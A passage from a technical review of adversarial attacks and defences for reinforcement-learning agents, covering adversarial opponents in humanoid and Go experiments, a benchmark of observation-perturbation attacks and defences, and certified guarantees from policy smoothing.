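Attacks through another agent's behaviour show the clearest contrast between old and fresh adversaries. Gleave and colleagues continued training their humanoid runner against the adversary, a blocker that had learned to fall down in front of it. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but a runner that trained only against it forgot how to play against a normal blocker. The runner forgot less when each training episode used either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random. The normal blocker then won 57% of episodes, up from 48% before the extra training.

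The team then trained new adversaries against both hardened runners, again with black-box access. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. However, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated fine-tuning could remove attacks that work by confusing the victim.

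Later work on Go gives less reason for that hope. Wang and colleagues had found that KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones survived in versions trained to resist the attack. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. Their attacker, like the one in the earlier Go attack, could query the victim's network but had no access to its weights or gradients.

KataGo's developer had already added the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-written positions that contained the ring. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the victim for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board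 directly, in case the convolutional architecture caused the weakness.

| Defence | Wins by an old adversary | Wins by a fresh adversary | Positions the victim examined per move against the fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 0% | 91% with a new trick, 65% with a ring | 512 and 4,096 |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Low single digits | 81% and 42%, by two adversaries | 512 and 65,536 |
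| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The new trick made KataGo give away two stones that it could not win back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training that adversary took 6% of the computation used for the victim. All the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack. A human player would find the differences between them trivial, yet a victim that had learned to handle one version still lost to the next.

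Searching more positions per move gave the victim some protection. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round victim won only 4% when that victim examined 4,096 positions per move. But the last adversary from the alternating training won 42% of its games when the victim examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

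Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, which suggests training against far more attacks. The bottleneck was finding them, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their alternating training. Neither the Go study nor the runner experiments included gradient attacks on the hardened victims, so we can't tell from them whether training against black-box opponents protects against a white-box attacker.

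### One benchmark for several attacks and defences

These studies used different victims, budgets and measures, so their results are hard to combine. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library that runs attacks and defences through a common set of tests. The attacks include FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the most influential readings. All three are white-box attacks. The defences leave the policy unchanged and process each observation just before the policy receives it.

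The benchmark covers three learning algorithms and two tasks, simulated lunar landing and motorway driving. For each combination of algorithm and task, Mohan and colleagues measured the return at five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and calculated the area under the resulting curve. They then divided this area by the area for the same policy without an attack or a defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

| Policy and attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Added random noise | Readings rounded to 4 bits | Attack detector |
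|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| Landing, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −2.019 |
| Landing, SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.827 | 0.387 | −0.633 |
| Landing, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Driving, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

On the landing task, FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN policy, while PGD did far more to the SAC policy. The attack settings offer a simpler explanation for FGSM's lead on the DQN policy than gradient masking, though masking is also possible. PGD took ten steps of ε/10 each, so it could change a reading by the full budget only if every step pushed that reading in the same direction, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget. The DQN and SAC policies also faced different budgets, because the library limits perturbations by their largest entry for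 policies with discrete actions and by their Euclidean length for policies with continuous actions.

The ranking of the defences also reverses. Averaging the last three observations recovered 27% of the SAC policy's score on the landing task under PGD, relative to the score without a defence. On the driving task, where the attack did no harm, it roughly halved the score. Mohan and colleagues describe this defence as consistently strong, which is true for landing but not for driving with SAC. The detector, which replaces suspicious observations with older ones, did more harm on the landing task than any attack.

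Some high scores are not evidence of robustness. The PPO driving policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, as it would if it ignored its observations. The PPO landing policy was so weak that perturbations often raised its score.

The library also computes its attacks from the gradient of the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards. An attacker who knew about the three-step averaging could get around it by repeating the same error. An error of 0.05 changes the average by only 0.017 if it lasts one step, but by the full 0.05 if it lasts three. The scores therefore show how the defences handle attacks made for an undefended policy. The current version has no black-box attacks and no adversarially trained or certified policies, so it provides no evidence for comparing white-box and black-box access.

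### Guarantees that hold for any attacker

These tests cannot rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that the victim's performance stays above some minimum for every perturbation within a stated budget. Knowing the victim's parameters helps an attacker choose among those perturbations, but the proof already covers all of them. The same minimum therefore applies to white-box and black-box attackers.

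Policy smoothing provides such a limit for whole episodes. At every step, the victim adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each reading and acts on the noisy result. Let p be the probability that its return reaches some target when nobody attacks. Suppose that the attacker's perturbations over the whole episode have a combined Euclidean length of at most B. The probability of reaching the target under attack is then at least

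$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad \sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le B^2,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The attack moves the centre of the noise by at most B/σ standard deviations. The noisy observations with and without the attack therefore overlap heavily when B is small, and the policy often cannot tell which case it is in. The bound allows for the worst way in which success could depend on the noise, and it holds even if the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing the earlier steps.

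With p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5σ leaves a probability of at least 78%, and one of length 2σ leaves at least 24%. These lengths are very small compared with the usual test budgets. If an attacker changes each of the walker's 17 normalised readings by 0.05 for 1,000 steps, the combined length is 0.05 × √17,000 ≈ 6.5. Keeping the 78% guarantee would then require noise with a standard deviation of 13, while normalised readings typically vary by about 1. The walker could not walk with that much noise in its readings, so p would no longer be 0.9.

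Estimating p also takes many episodes. If the smoothed policy succeeds in all of 1,000 trials, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.997. The guaranteed probability of success then stays above one half up to a length of about 2.75σ. With σ = 0.2, that length corresponds to an error of about 0.004 in every reading at every step, less than a tenth of the usual budget. Real attacks of that size might do much less harm than the bound permits, but Zheng and colleagues did not test smoothed policies against IMAP.

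Zheng and colleagues note that the noise can lower the return even without an attack. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 reduced the DQN landing policy's score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.728, and they did not calculate a guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. Someone who controls the victim's software could read the random numbers and choose perturbations that cancel them. The guarantee covers only observation errors within B. A strong change in brightness exceeds that limit, and a push to the torso, a worn motor or an opponent lying in the runner's path is not an observation error.
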